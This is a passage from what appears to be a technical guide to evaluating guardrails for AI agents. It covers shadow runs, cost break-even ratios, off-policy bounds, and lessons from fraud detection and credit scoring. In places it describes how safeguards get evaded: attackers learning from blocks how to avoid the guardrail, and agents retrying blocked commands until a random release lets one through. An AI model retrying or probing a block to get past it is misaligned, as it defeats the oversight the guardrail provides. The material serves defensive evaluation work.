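Suppose the team reviews all 2,000 flags, replays 40 of the 80 harmful ones with a block, and finds that 30 end safely. The estimate of e is then 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%, which puts the break-even ratio between 28 and 40. This whole range is below 50, so the replays would support enforcement if the simulated users behaved like real ones and the harms were similar in size.

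### Comparing two guardrails

If the new guardrail would replace an incumbent, only the cases where they disagree affect the difference in total cost. Suppose the incumbent flags 1,500 of the million actions:

| | Actions | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both guardrails block | 1,200 | 60 | 1,140 |
| Only the new one blocks | 800 | 20 | 780 |
| Only the incumbent blocks | 300 | 5 | 295 |

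The new guardrail would stop 15 more harmful actions than the incumbent and 485 more harmless ones, a ratio of about 32. Replacing the incumbent is therefore worthwhile if h/c is greater than about 32/e. This is a stricter test than for switching on the new guardrail where there was none, where the ratio is 24. The test for adding it as a second layer is stricter still, because that would stop 20 more harmful actions and 780 more harmless ones, a ratio of 39.

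If both guardrails respond to a flagged action in the same way, the 1,200 blocks they share add the same amount to each one's total cost, whatever effects those blocks have. To compare total costs, the team can therefore spend its whole review budget on the 1,100 disagreements. Ratios such as precision also depend on the shared blocks. The new guardrail has lower precision than the incumbent (4% against 4.3%), but at the team's value of 50 it is better if every block works.

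*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cancellation to compare decision rules when some outcomes are missing. It calculates a range for the difference between two rules directly, which removes the uncertainty about cases where both rules make the same decision. That uncertainty can't affect the comparison, but the common approach of calculating a range for each rule and subtracting one from the other counts it twice.

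### When blocks affect unflagged cases

The break-even formula and the disagreement rule assume that enforcement leaves unflagged cases as they were. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, found an exception on Facebook. From a dataset of 412 million comments, they compared those scoring just above the threshold for automatic deletion with those just below it. In threads that had 20 or fewer comments before the deletion, removing a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people in the thread. Users whose comments were deleted also broke the rules less and posted less afterwards, though the drop in posting faded sooner. A shadow log records only would-be deletions, so it would not have shown these reductions in rule-breaking.

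Enforcement can also increase harm in unflagged cases, for instance if attackers learn from blocks how to avoid the guardrail. If every block works but attackers double the 20 misses in the example to 40, enforcement would prevent a net 60 harms instead of 80, and the break-even ratio would rise from 24 to 32. If enforcement instead discouraged half of the misses, the ratio would fall to about 21. Evaluators can't tell from a shadow run's flags or reviews which of these will happen.

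### Worst-case bounds

Most statistical methods for working without overlap give a range of possible values instead of a single estimate, an approach called partial identification.

The simplest method assumes only that each outcome lies between known limits. Suppose the loss from blocking an action is equivalent to between 0 and 50 interruptions. The total loss from the 2,000 blocks would then be between 0 and 100,000. Without the guardrail, the same actions produce a loss of 4,000 (80 harms at 50 each), so enforcement could reduce the loss by as much as 4,000 or increase it by as much as 96,000.

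These are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who published them in 1990. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, note that such bounds always include an effect of zero. Their bounds can exclude zero because they apply the worst case only to cases without overlap and use ordinary estimates for the rest. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the width of their bounds equals the share of cases without overlap. Their method also assumes that the analyst has recorded everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

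This method works poorly on a shadow log, even though the guardrail would block only 0.2% of actions. The range for the average cost per action is narrow, at 0.2% of the possible spread, but the whole effect of enforcement comes from that same 0.2% of actions. No blocks took place in the log, so ordinary estimates can't show a benefit in any part of it.

The team can narrow the range by assuming more about blocks. If every wrong block causes exactly one interruption, and a correct block prevents between none and all of the harm, the result is between a loss of 1,920 and a gain of 2,080. These limits come from setting e to 0 and 100% in the break-even formula. This range is far more useful than the first, but its lower limit no longer holds if blocks sometimes cause new harm, as they did in *AgentGuard*.

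### Bounds from similar cases

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) gets tighter bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. The analyst chooses a distance measure between cases and a limit on how fast the average outcome can change with distance. For example, suppose blocking one kind of action causes an average loss of 5, and the limit is a change of 2 per unit of distance. Blocking an action 1.5 units away would then cause an average loss between 2 and 8. The bounds for an untried case are where the ranges from all the tried cases overlap.

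The results depend heavily on the choice of limit. In a test with a public dataset on yeast, the strictest limits were inconsistent with the larger samples. Looser limits produced ranges that contained the true value about 98% of the time in samples of 10,000, up from about 70% in samples of 1,000. But the loosest finite limit was so weak that changing one feature by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, could move the expected outcome from one extreme to the other.

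With a pure shadow log, this method can't tighten the worst-case bounds, because there are no blocked cases to measure distance from. An existing guardrail that actually blocks actions would supply some, but similarity may still be unreliable for agent actions. For example, the commands to delete a local branch and a remote one can look almost the same but have different consequences.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) also extrapolates from a fixed rule, one that scores the risk of releasing people before trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The method changes the rule only where the data show that a change is safe. It recommends classifying some people as lower risk if new violent crimes are given a low enough weight, and keeps the existing rule if the weight is high. For a guardrail in shadow, the existing rule is to allow everything, so the same caution would prevent none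 of the 100 harms.

### Comparisons near a threshold

If an enforced guardrail has a fixed threshold, the effect of a block can be estimated by comparing outcomes for actions that score just below and just above it. With a guardrail that blocks actions scoring 0.80 or more, actions scoring 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, but the guardrail blocks only those scoring 0.81. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study of Facebook comments used this design.

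Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend the idea to policies with many inputs and actions. For each case, they average the logging policy's probability of each action over a small neighbourhood of similar cases. Near a boundary, this average is above zero for both actions even if the policy is never random. They applied the method to data from Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers got a coupon, and predicted that offering more coupons would raise revenue by more than the extra coupons cost.

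The method needs three assumptions. The average outcome of each action must not jump at the threshold, the log must contain each action somewhere, and the difference between two actions must be the same for all cases. A pure shadow log fails the second assumption because the guardrail doesn't block anything. A log from an incumbent guardrail that enforces its decisions would satisfy it. The third assumption is false for guardrails, because blocking helps when an action is harmful and hurts when it is harmless. Without that assumption, the result applies only to cases near the threshold, which is still enough to judge a small change to the incumbent's threshold if the team can find out what happened in those sessions.

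### Bounding a difference directly

Li asks when a log can establish the difference between two policies even though it can't establish the value of either. The answer depends on the actions that the logging policy never took. If both policies choose such an action with the same probability, its unknown outcome cancels. Otherwise, the width of the range for the difference is:

width = (highest possible outcome − lowest possible outcome) × average of Σ |π(a | x) − π₀(a | x)|

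Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the policy it would replace, and the sum covers only actions that the logging policy never took in context x.

With the new guardrail and the incumbent from the earlier example, only the 1,100 disagreements add to the width of the range. If outcomes can differ by up to 50 interruptions, the range is 55,000 interruptions wide. If neither guardrail had been in force and the team had subtracted separate ranges for their 2,000 and 1,500 blocks, the width would have been 175,000. The direct range is less than a third as wide, but the difference between the two guardrails in the example is only 265. Without randomisation, the team can calculate the difference exactly from the log only if the guardrails never disagree.

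Li also tested a compromise that adopts the new policy's choice only where it matches the old one or the log contains evidence on both choices. In all five tests with public questions about tool use, the log alone could determine the size of the improvement, apart from sampling error, but not the value of either policy. Once Li allowed for sampling error, none of the study's 15 public tests could rule out that the change brought no improvement. Applied to a pure shadow log, this compromise would never block anything.

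### Borrowing evidence

Some newer methods use evidence from outside the logging policy's own choices. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that people shown the same ranked list click on different items. Those clicks supply the variation that a fixed ranking rule lacks. A shadow guardrail has no equivalent source of variation, because it never blocks any user. Tamano's method matches cases on an earlier context instead of the current one, which helps if the logging policy sometimes blocked after similar earlier events, but in a pure shadow log it never blocked at all.

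*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) instead combines logs from several settings, so that one can supply evidence on actions that never occurred in another. This could suit a company that already enforces the guardrail in one product and runs it in shadow mode in a second. The company would have to assume that some of what it learns about blocks in the first product carries over to the second. But engineers who use an internal coding agent may respond to a refusal by finding a safer command, while customers of a support agent may give up.

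## Releasing or blocking a random share of flagged cases

Randomising some decisions on flagged actions restores the overlap that a pure shadow log lacks. During the shadow run, the team can block a random share of flagged actions and see what the agents do next. Once the guardrail is in force, the team can release a random share and see what the guardrail has been stopping.

### Blocking some flags during the shadow run

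Suppose the team in the example blocks a random 10% of its 2,000 flagged actions, and each flagged action is in a separate session. It would block about 192 harmless actions and eight harmful ones.

The 192 wrong blocks are enough to measure how much a wrong block raises the rate of failed tasks. If 30% of those sessions fail to finish the user's task, compared with 10% of the sessions with harmless flags that went ahead, a wrong block raises the failure rate by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points.

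Eight harmful actions are too few to measure how much harm a block prevents. If six of the eight sessions end safely, the estimate of e is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from 41% to 93%. The break-even ratio could then be anything from 26 to 59, a range that includes the team's value of 50. Blocking half of the flags would give about 40 harmful blocks, as many as in the sandbox replays, but with real users responding. It would also prevent more harm during the test, but 960 blocks would be wrong.

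Reviewers should label these flags using only what happened up to the flag. The rest of the session may show damage from an action that ran, but not from one the guardrail blocked, so reviewers who read the whole session would find more harm in the unblocked group even if the two groups were otherwise identical. The test also provides little evidence about attackers, because the guardrail blocks only one flag in ten and they rarely encounter a block.

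### How Stripe released payments

Stripe had the opposite problem because its fraud model was already blocking payments. The model gives each payment a score, and in Michael Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, published in 2018, the example model blocks every payment that scores above 50. Blocking creates the selective labels problem and also makes the training data for the next model worse. Manapat describes retraining a model a year later with the same features and the same amount of data, and getting much worse results. Fraudsters had adapted, but not enough to explain the drop. The earlier model had blocked much of the fraud, so the new one had fewer examples to learn from.

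Stripe's first solution was to release a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures for one million payments:

| | Payments | Payments with a known outcome | Known frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

Since 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments were fraudulent, precision is 80%. Each released payment stands for 20 flagged payments, so there were about 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Adding the 10,000 below it gives a total of 90,000, so recall is 80,000/90,000, or 0.89. This is the recall of the model's flags, but Stripe would have stopped only 76,000 of the flagged frauds because it released the other 4,000.

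A guardrail team can't calculate recall the same way. Stripe knew about the 10,000 misses because cardholders report fraud on payments that went through, though Manapat allows about 60 days for the disputes to arrive. Most harmful agent actions go unreported, so releasing flagged cases would help the team estimate precision but not the number of misses.

### Releasing fewer of the highest scores

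Stripe later replaced the flat 5% with a release probability that falls as the score rises. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it is expensive and provides little information, while a payment that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. Manapat gives the example of a risk team that accepts $10,000 a month in fraud losses from released payments. Most of that budget should go to payments near the threshold, with perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments released.

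For each payment, the system draws a random number and releases the payment if the number is below its release probability. It logs the score, the probability, the model's original decision and the decision that took effect. Analysts then drop the blocked payments and apply inverse propensity weights to the rest. An example in the talk has four payments with known outcomes:

| Score | Probability of going ahead | Weight | Fraudulent? |
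|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | No |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Yes |

The payments above 50 have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. All the fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 100% and leave recall unchanged. Lowering it to 40 would give 60% precision and 100% recall. Stripe could evaluate any number of thresholds or new models this way from one log, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions it runs.

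Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, and both jumped whenever a payment with a weight of, say, 10,000 entered or left the window. Manapat suggests measuring the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating the estimate on about 1,000 random resamples of the log. But resampling can't include a rare payment that hasn't occurred yet, so the error bars may be too narrow until one does.

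The team in the example has less reason than Stripe to vary the release probability by score. If the team has a fixed budget for released harm and uses a doubly robust estimator, it can estimate the number of harmful flags most precisely by making each flag's release probability proportional to √((1 − q)/h), where q is the chance that the flagged action is harmful and h is the cost of that harm. At Stripe's highest scores, q is close to 1, so the best probability is close to zero. In the example, q is about 7% for the 1,000 highest-scoring flags and 1% for the rest, so the best probabilities are almost equal. The cost of the harm makes a much bigger difference, because a flag whose harm would cost 100 times as much should have a tenth of the release probability.

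If the team only wants to know whether to raise the threshold, it is still better to release low-scoring flags. Fifty releases from the 1,000 lower-scoring flags would include 0.4 harmful actions on average, compared with 3.6 from the 1,000 higher-scoring flags.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that insurers pick claims to investigate with a probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. Investigating a claim takes staff time but, unlike releasing a flagged case, lets no extra fraud through, so insurers have no reason to avoid the most suspicious claims.

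### Drawing once per session or customer

Payments, like an agent's steps, can depend on one another. Manapat points out that a fraudster may try a declined card ten times in a row, and recommends releasing or blocking the whole checkout session.

Agents also retry blocked commands. If the guardrail releases each flagged action with a probability of 5%, an agent that repeats a command 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through. Drawing once per session and applying the result to every retry keeps the chance at 5%. Where attackers can easily open new sessions, the team should draw once per customer. The same applies when the team blocks a random share of flagged actions in shadow. If it blocked 10% of them with a new draw for each attempt, an agent that retried after a block would have a 90% chance of succeeding on its second attempt.

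Larger units make the experiment less precise and each release riskier. If the 2,000 flags came from 200 sessions, a 5% release would cover only ten sessions, and every later flagged action in those sessions would go ahead as well.

### Who still releases cases

Manapat's talk is evidence of what Stripe did up to 2018. The abstract of another Stripe talk from that year, Senthil Nathan's *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, also lists this kind of evaluation among the problems the company had solved. Stripe's *How we built it*, from about 2023, reports that the company blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. It doesn't explain how Stripe measured that rate or mention random release, so Stripe may have stopped using the method.

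According to Adyen's *Control traffic*, the payment company settles a very small random share of transactions regardless of their risk, which it calls standard practice in the industry. It excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments it has refused several times in a row, and payments from high-risk countries. These exclusions limit losses, but they leave the sample with no information about large payments.

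In *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*, Zamir puts the typical control group at 1% of traffic and considers the method practical only for companies with enough volume to get a meaningful result and enough money to cover the fraud losses.

### Too few harmful releases

The company in the example doesn't have that volume. Releasing 5% of 2,000 flags would mean 100 releases a month, about four of them harmful. As in the earlier review example, four out of 100 is too few to show whether precision is above the 2% minimum. About 9% of months would have no more than one harmful release by chance, which the team could easily mistake for a real drop in precision.

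This problem doesn't arise in Manapat's invented example because 9% of the payments are fraudulent. The real rate is around one payment in 1,000, according to Stripe's newer account. At that rate and the same recall, a 5% release would yield about 45 frauds per million payments, compared with 4,000 in Manapat's example.

The guardrail team could pool several months of releases, but then its evidence would be older. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies this trade-off for systems that approve, block or send each payment to an analyst. Deng's method automates a range of scores only if random audits show that the error rate there is low enough, and leaves the other cases with analysts. It also adds an allowance for change that grows with the average age of the audits. Deng proves that some such assumption is necessary, because past labels can't establish the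 current error rate if that rate may change without limit. In tests on three public datasets with simulated audits, sparse auditing delayed automation, while heavy auditing eventually took up more of the analysts' time than it saved.

In the example, four months of releases might include 16 harmful actions out of 400, which puts the lower limit on precision at 2.5%. If the team allows for precision falling by half a percentage point a month, and the releases are two months old on average, it has to subtract one percentage point. The lower limit becomes 1.5%, and the guardrail no longer meets the 2% minimum.

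Reading 100 flagged cases would give the same interval as releasing 100, without letting any harm happen. Release is more informative only when reviewers can't tell from the content whether an action is harmful, but its outcome would show whether it was and someone would notice that outcome.

Releasing flagged cases at random does little net harm on average. If one harmful action counts as much as 50 interruptions, four harmful releases count as much as 200, and the other 96 releases avoid 96 interruptions from wrong blocks. The net harm is equivalent to 104 interruptions a month, assuming every block works. But a random draw can release a single action that does far more damage than the average.

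### When release is unacceptable

An experiment at TikTok shows the danger of withholding a safeguard at random. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) describes a confidential company document about a safeguard meant to stop the app from surrounding users with harmful content. TikTok switched it off for a random 10% of US users, about 15 million people, partly to measure its effect on the number of daily users. One of the people selected was a 16-year-old who received thousands of videos on themes such as hopelessness and suicide. He died by suicide within a month of his selection, though nobody can know whether the safeguard would have prevented his death.

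TikTok's own review recommended a control group of under 1% and a seven-day test instead of one lasting up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*. A former safety team leader said that TikTok should also have excluded minors and suicide videos. TikTok called the test routine and said it had since refined its methods. In a letter to TikTok published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), two senators accepted that testing for effectiveness is common, but objected to measuring how safety affected engagement and to including children. They also asked whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand.

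Most of these objections would apply to a guardrail team randomly releasing flagged cases that could cause severe harm. Releasing a smaller share exposes fewer people, but the harm is just as serious for those who suffer it. Random release is easier to defend for payment fraud than for leaks of medical records, because a company can cap the money lost and repay whoever bears the loss, but it can't undo a leak.

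Releasing flagged cases also raises the issue of consent. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) reports the state's claim that TikTok gave some users who turned on a safety tool a version that did nothing. The company has broadly denied the state's allegations and says it tests features as most companies do. A business that tells its customers a guardrail is protecting them, then secretly releases some of the flagged actions, would be open to a similar charge. It could instead ask customers to opt in.

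However, customers can't consent for everyone an agent might harm. It may send a stranger's address to the wrong person or take money from someone who has never heard of the company. Clinical research has the same gap. In the University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, the researcher Seema Shah says that "no one is on the hook" for risks to other people, because ethics boards are responsible only for a trial's participants.

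A shadow run raises the same objection, since it lets every flagged action go ahead, but at that stage the team doesn't yet know whether blocking does more good than harm. Once it has enough evidence to enforce the guardrail, releasing flagged cases means withholding a protection it believes in. Even during a shadow run, the team can decide in advance to stop any flagged action that might do serious damage, such as wiping a production database. It shouldn't let such actions go ahead just to learn what happens, even though stopping them leaves that unknown.

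### Substitutes for release

**Human review before execution.** The guardrail can hold a random share of flagged actions until a person has reviewed them, then run those approved. Reviewing 100 actions a month at five minutes each would take one person about eight hours. Unless the reviewer makes a mistake, only harmless actions run, after a delay. However, the team sees outcomes only for approved actions.

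The team can replay a blocked action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and inspect the result. This works well for a command that deletes files, provided the sandbox includes the relevant files and permissions, but poorly for an email or a payment, where the harm depends on what other people do next.

*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) recommends two ways to reduce the losses from releasing cases. A lender can approve some applicants who fall just short of its usual standard but none below a fixed lower limit, or start with a very small loan. The second option is less informative, because someone who repays a small loan may still default on a large one.

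A guardrail team can similarly release only flags near the threshold, or only actions below a severity limit, such as refunds under $20. It can also make released actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a folder users can restore them from. The results apply only to the kinds of action the team was willing to release, so finding that small refunds are mostly harmless wouldn't justify allowing large ones.

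Zamir suggests looking for blocked customers who later return and behave normally, which is good evidence that the block was a mistake. A user running a blocked command by hand is weaker evidence, because people also run harmful commands. Companies can also ask users whether they wanted the blocked action, but Zamir warns against automatically lifting the block when they say yes, since attackers would say yes too.

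**Statistical matching.** Tocker (2022) notes in *Virtual Control Group* that control groups let bad activity into the system and that product or regulatory constraints often rule them out. He instead estimated how many blocked payments were fraudulent by matching each blocked payment with the ten allowed payments closest to it in predicted risk. On public credit-card data, the estimated fraud rate was off by an average of 3.3 percentage points. In a simulation where the risk model had the wrong form, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 76% of the time. An error of 3.3 points may be tolerable when most blocked payments are fraudulent, but it is nearly as large as the 4% precision of the guardrail in the example.

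## What credit-risk testing teaches

Lenders have tested new decision rules on live applicants for decades, and their tests usually start with something close to a shadow run. Lenders also face the selective labels problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

### Champion–challenger testing

A scorecard converts facts about an applicant, such as income and missed payments, into a score, and the lender approves applicants whose score passes a cut-off. Champion–challenger testing compares the scorecard in use, called the champion, with a proposed replacement, called the challenger. The credit-scoring company FICO says in *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* that its software for such tests dates to the mid-1980s.

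At first the champion makes every decision, while the challenger scores the same applicants in parallel. The challenger then decides for a small random share of applicants. After several months or a year, the lender compares repayment between the two groups. If the challenger did better, it becomes the new champion, and the lender tests further challengers against it. A guardrail's shadow run is like the parallel scoring, and blocking a random share of the cases it flags is like letting the challenger decide.

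Suppose a lender gets 100,000 applications. Each scorecard would approve 60,000 of them, and the two agree on 54,000, so each would approve 6,000 people whom the other would reject. While the champion makes all the decisions, the lender sees how the champion's 6,000 repay but can't learn whether the challenger's 6,000 would have repaid, because they get no loans. The lender then lets the challenger decide for a random 5% of the next 100,000 applicants. That group of 5,000 includes about 300 people whom only the challenger would approve.

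If 30 of those 300 default within a year, their default rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. If the rate is 16% among people whom only the champion would approve, the challenger is clearly approving better borrowers. Comparing everyone the challenger would approve with everyone the champion would approve is less conclusive. If the default rate is 4% among people both scorecards approve, the overall rates are 4.6% for the challenger's loans and 5.2% for the champion's, and the difference is smaller than its margin of error of about 0.8 points. The lender can isolate the disagreements only if it logged both scores for every applicant.

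Defaults take months to appear, so lenders also look for earlier evidence. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of a 2007 manual for US bank examiners, recommends benchmarking a scorecard before outcomes are known by comparing its output with another model or data source. The FDIC warns that a difference doesn't necessarily mean the scorecard is wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction. Unlike most guardrail teams, however, a lender can eventually resolve the disagreement using records of who defaulted.

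### Filling in the missing outcomes

A challenger's random share covers only some of the people whom the champion rejects, and the outcomes for most rejected applicants remain unknown. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses LendingClub's records for 2012, in which 53,367 loans have a known outcome and 8,644 of those (16%) went bad. LendingClub rejected another 337,277 applications. If it had approved them too, anywhere from 2% to 89% of all the loans could have gone bad.

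A lender could find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid by approving everyone for a while, but the FDIC considers that too expensive to do just to improve a model. Many lenders instead use reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes with assumptions. The crudest method is to count every rejected applicant as a default. Another is to train a model on accepted applicants and use its predictions as labels for the rejected ones. A variant called parcelling groups rejected applicants by score and assumes a default rate for each group, which can be higher than the rate among accepted applicants with similar scores.

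Reweighting is inverse propensity scoring applied to loan approvals. If a lender accepted 10 of 100 applicants in one score band and 2 of the 10 defaulted, the estimate for the whole band is 20 defaults.

That estimate is right only if the 90 rejected applicants were as likely to repay as the ten accepted ones. Suppose a loan officer turned down everyone with a court judgment for unpaid debt, but the data don't record those judgments. The rejected applicants would be worse risks than accepted ones with the same score, and no set of weights could correct for it. Methods based on the economist James Heckman's work try to handle this case by modelling acceptance and repayment together, but they need assumptions about the unrecorded factors.

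The data often can't test these assumptions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a German bank's records of 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. The paper reproduces an earlier correction for the missing outcomes and concludes that the data don't determine the bias the correction was meant to remove.

Inconsistent record-keeping adds to the problem. LendingClub records the amount that rejected applicants requested, but for accepted applicants it records the loan amount, which staff may have reduced. The German bank coded loan duration differently in its files of accepted and rejected applicants. A model could learn to treat such differences as differences in risk, so a guardrail team should store blocked and allowed actions in the same format.

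### A lender that accepted almost everyone

Researchers can test reject inference only if they know how rejected applicants would have repaid. John Banasik and Jonathan Crook obtained such data from a British lender that occasionally accepted nearly everyone, absorbing the losses so that it wouldn't need reject inference. Their 2007 paper, *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, used records of 12,208 applicants. About 35% were "bad", meaning that their account went to debt recovery within 12 months.

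At the lender's normal cut-off, models trained only on applicants the lender would accept predicted repayment across all applicants just as well as models trained on everyone, so reject inference had no loss of accuracy to correct. The accepted group already contained many poor risks, since the lender normally accepted two-thirds of applicants and nearly 30% of those were bad.

To simulate a stricter lender, they built an acceptance rule from the Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh ones. A model trained only on the top fifth correctly classified 70.2% of a test group representing all applicants. A model trained on everyone correctly classified 73.7%, so even perfect reject inference could have improved accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points.

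Reweighting slightly lowered the model's accuracy, to 69.2%. In the data used to build the model, 37 accepted applicants with a very low estimated chance of acceptance had to represent 4,604 rejected ones. Of those 37, 31 (84%) were good risks, compared with 61% of all the rejected applicants. A Heckman-style correction didn't help either.

Most of the 3.5 points could have come from knowing the true share of bad risks among all applicants. The model trained on the top fifth of applicants was fairly good at ranking, but its cut-off was too lenient because it had seen too few bad risks. With a cut-off chosen to match the true share, it classified 72.6% correctly. Approving a few hundred applicants at random would be enough to estimate that share to within about five points. The equivalent number for a guardrail is the base rate, which is far too low to estimate from a sample that small.

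The result also held for a more detailed coding of the same data. In *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, Banasik and Crook found that perfect reject inference could have gained 5.3 points for the strictest lender, but reweighting lowered accuracy at three of the four acceptance levels they tried. They also recount David Hand and William Henley's objection to the whole approach, which is that if one model describes accepted and rejected applicants equally well, a lender can learn it from the accepted ones alone. Otherwise, Hand and Henley argue, the model has the wrong form, and the lender should replace it instead of adjusting the weights.

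### Measuring a scorecard's accuracy

A team with a frozen guardrail is more interested in measuring it than in training a better model. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied both problems with data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved some applicants at random, without scoring them, to get an unbiased test sample. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row.

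| Group | Applications | Share bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after scoring | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejected after scoring | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

The random sample shows how misleading the accepted loans are, though the figures don't fit together exactly. Even if every rejected applicant had been a bad risk, the bad rate across the first two groups would be only 58%, compared with 66% in the random sample. The dataset probably contains a larger share of accepted loans than Monedo's usual business, in which it accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. At those acceptance rates, 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have to be bad risks to produce the 66%.

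The researchers trained a scorecard on accepted loans, estimated its performance in several ways without the random sample, and then checked each estimate against that sample. The last column of this table concerns the bad rate among approved applicants if only the 20% to 40% that the scorecard rates safest are approved.

| Evaluation method | Typical error in AUC | Typical error in the bad rate |
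|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust estimator | Not available | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

An AUC error of 0.123 is serious. The scorecard's true AUC was about 0.80, so an error of that size would put the estimate at about 0.68 or 0.92. A lender using that estimate could easily pick the wrong scorecard or approve too many applicants.

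Bayesian evaluation gives each rejected applicant a probability of being a bad risk, usually taken from the scorecard already in use. A computer then uses these probabilities to assign random labels. An applicant with a 70% probability, for example, gets the label "bad" in about 70% of the draws. The computer calculates the new scorecard's AUC on accepted and rejected applicants together, then repeats this with new labels until the average AUC stabilizes.

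The doubly robust estimator's error was more than three times that of ignoring the rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues explain that the estimator normally has an observed result for every case, whichever action the logging policy chose, but a rejected applicant yields no result to check the scorecard's prediction against. A model trained on accepted applicants therefore had to predict the results for all the rejected ones, and with 2,409 features per applicant, it did so badly. The estimator also can't produce an AUC, because it needs a measure that can be calculated for each loan separately.

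Its estimates of the bad rate varied less from trial to trial than any other method's, so a lender without a random sample would have had no warning that the estimates were wrong.

Bayesian evaluation did well here, but its results depend on the probabilities it starts with. In simulated lending data, evaluation on accepted loans alone put the bad rate at about 1%, when the true rate was 21%. Bayesian evaluation halved the typical error, but the error was still nine points. Its accuracy also fell when simulated staff overrode the scorecard using information missing from the data, though it remained more accurate than the alternatives.

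For a guardrail, the result would depend almost entirely on the starting probabilities. If the team in the example gave each of the 998,000 unflagged actions a 0.002% chance of being harmful, the method would estimate about 20 misses and a recall of 80%. With a 0.1% chance, it would estimate 998 misses and a recall of 7%. A difference of about a tenth of a percentage point would hardly matter to a lender, but here it changes the conclusion, and the team can't tell from the log which probability is right.

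Better evaluation was worth far more to the lender than better training. The researchers' own reject inference method, which labels only a small, carefully chosen set of rejected applicants, raised AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and cut the bad rate among approved applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. Counting all rejected applicants as bad lowered AUC to 0.668. Assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the money owed on each default, the researchers estimated that better training would add $2.97 of profit per loan, while using Bayesian evaluation to choose how many applicants to approve would add $29.27.

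*Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* (Barakova, Glennon and Palvia) likewise found, in a nationally representative sample of credit records, that ignoring rejected applicants made predicted default rates much less accurate but had little effect on how well scores ranked people. It also found that testing scores only on accepted applicants can give misleading results. Similarly, a guardrail can rank actions well enough to be useful while giving its owners a badly wrong estimate of how much harm gets through.

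### What bank supervisors expect

US regulators have long expected banks to check their models against outcomes. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The new guidance covers how banks develop, test, monitor and oversee models.

Outcomes analysis, one part of testing, compares a model's outputs with what happened. If a scorecard predicted that 5% of a group would default, the bank counts how many did. The agencies let the method depend on the data available. A team without recorded outcomes could therefore use reviewers' labels on a random sample, though these are weaker evidence than outcomes.

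The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. In the running example, someone outside the team that built the guardrail could approve the 2% precision minimum before the shadow run, check a sample of the reviewers' labels, and stop the launch if the evidence fell short. This needs no outcome data, so it is one of the easiest banking practices to copy.

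SR 26-2 isn't binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act on legal violations or on unsafe practices caused by poor model management. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A guardrail that prompts a language model for its verdicts would probably fall outside it, and so would a fixed refund limit, because the agencies exclude simple rules with no statistical theory behind them. The guidance would cover a conventional statistical classifier. For anything it excludes, the agencies still expect banks to determine suitable controls through their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdrew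 its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

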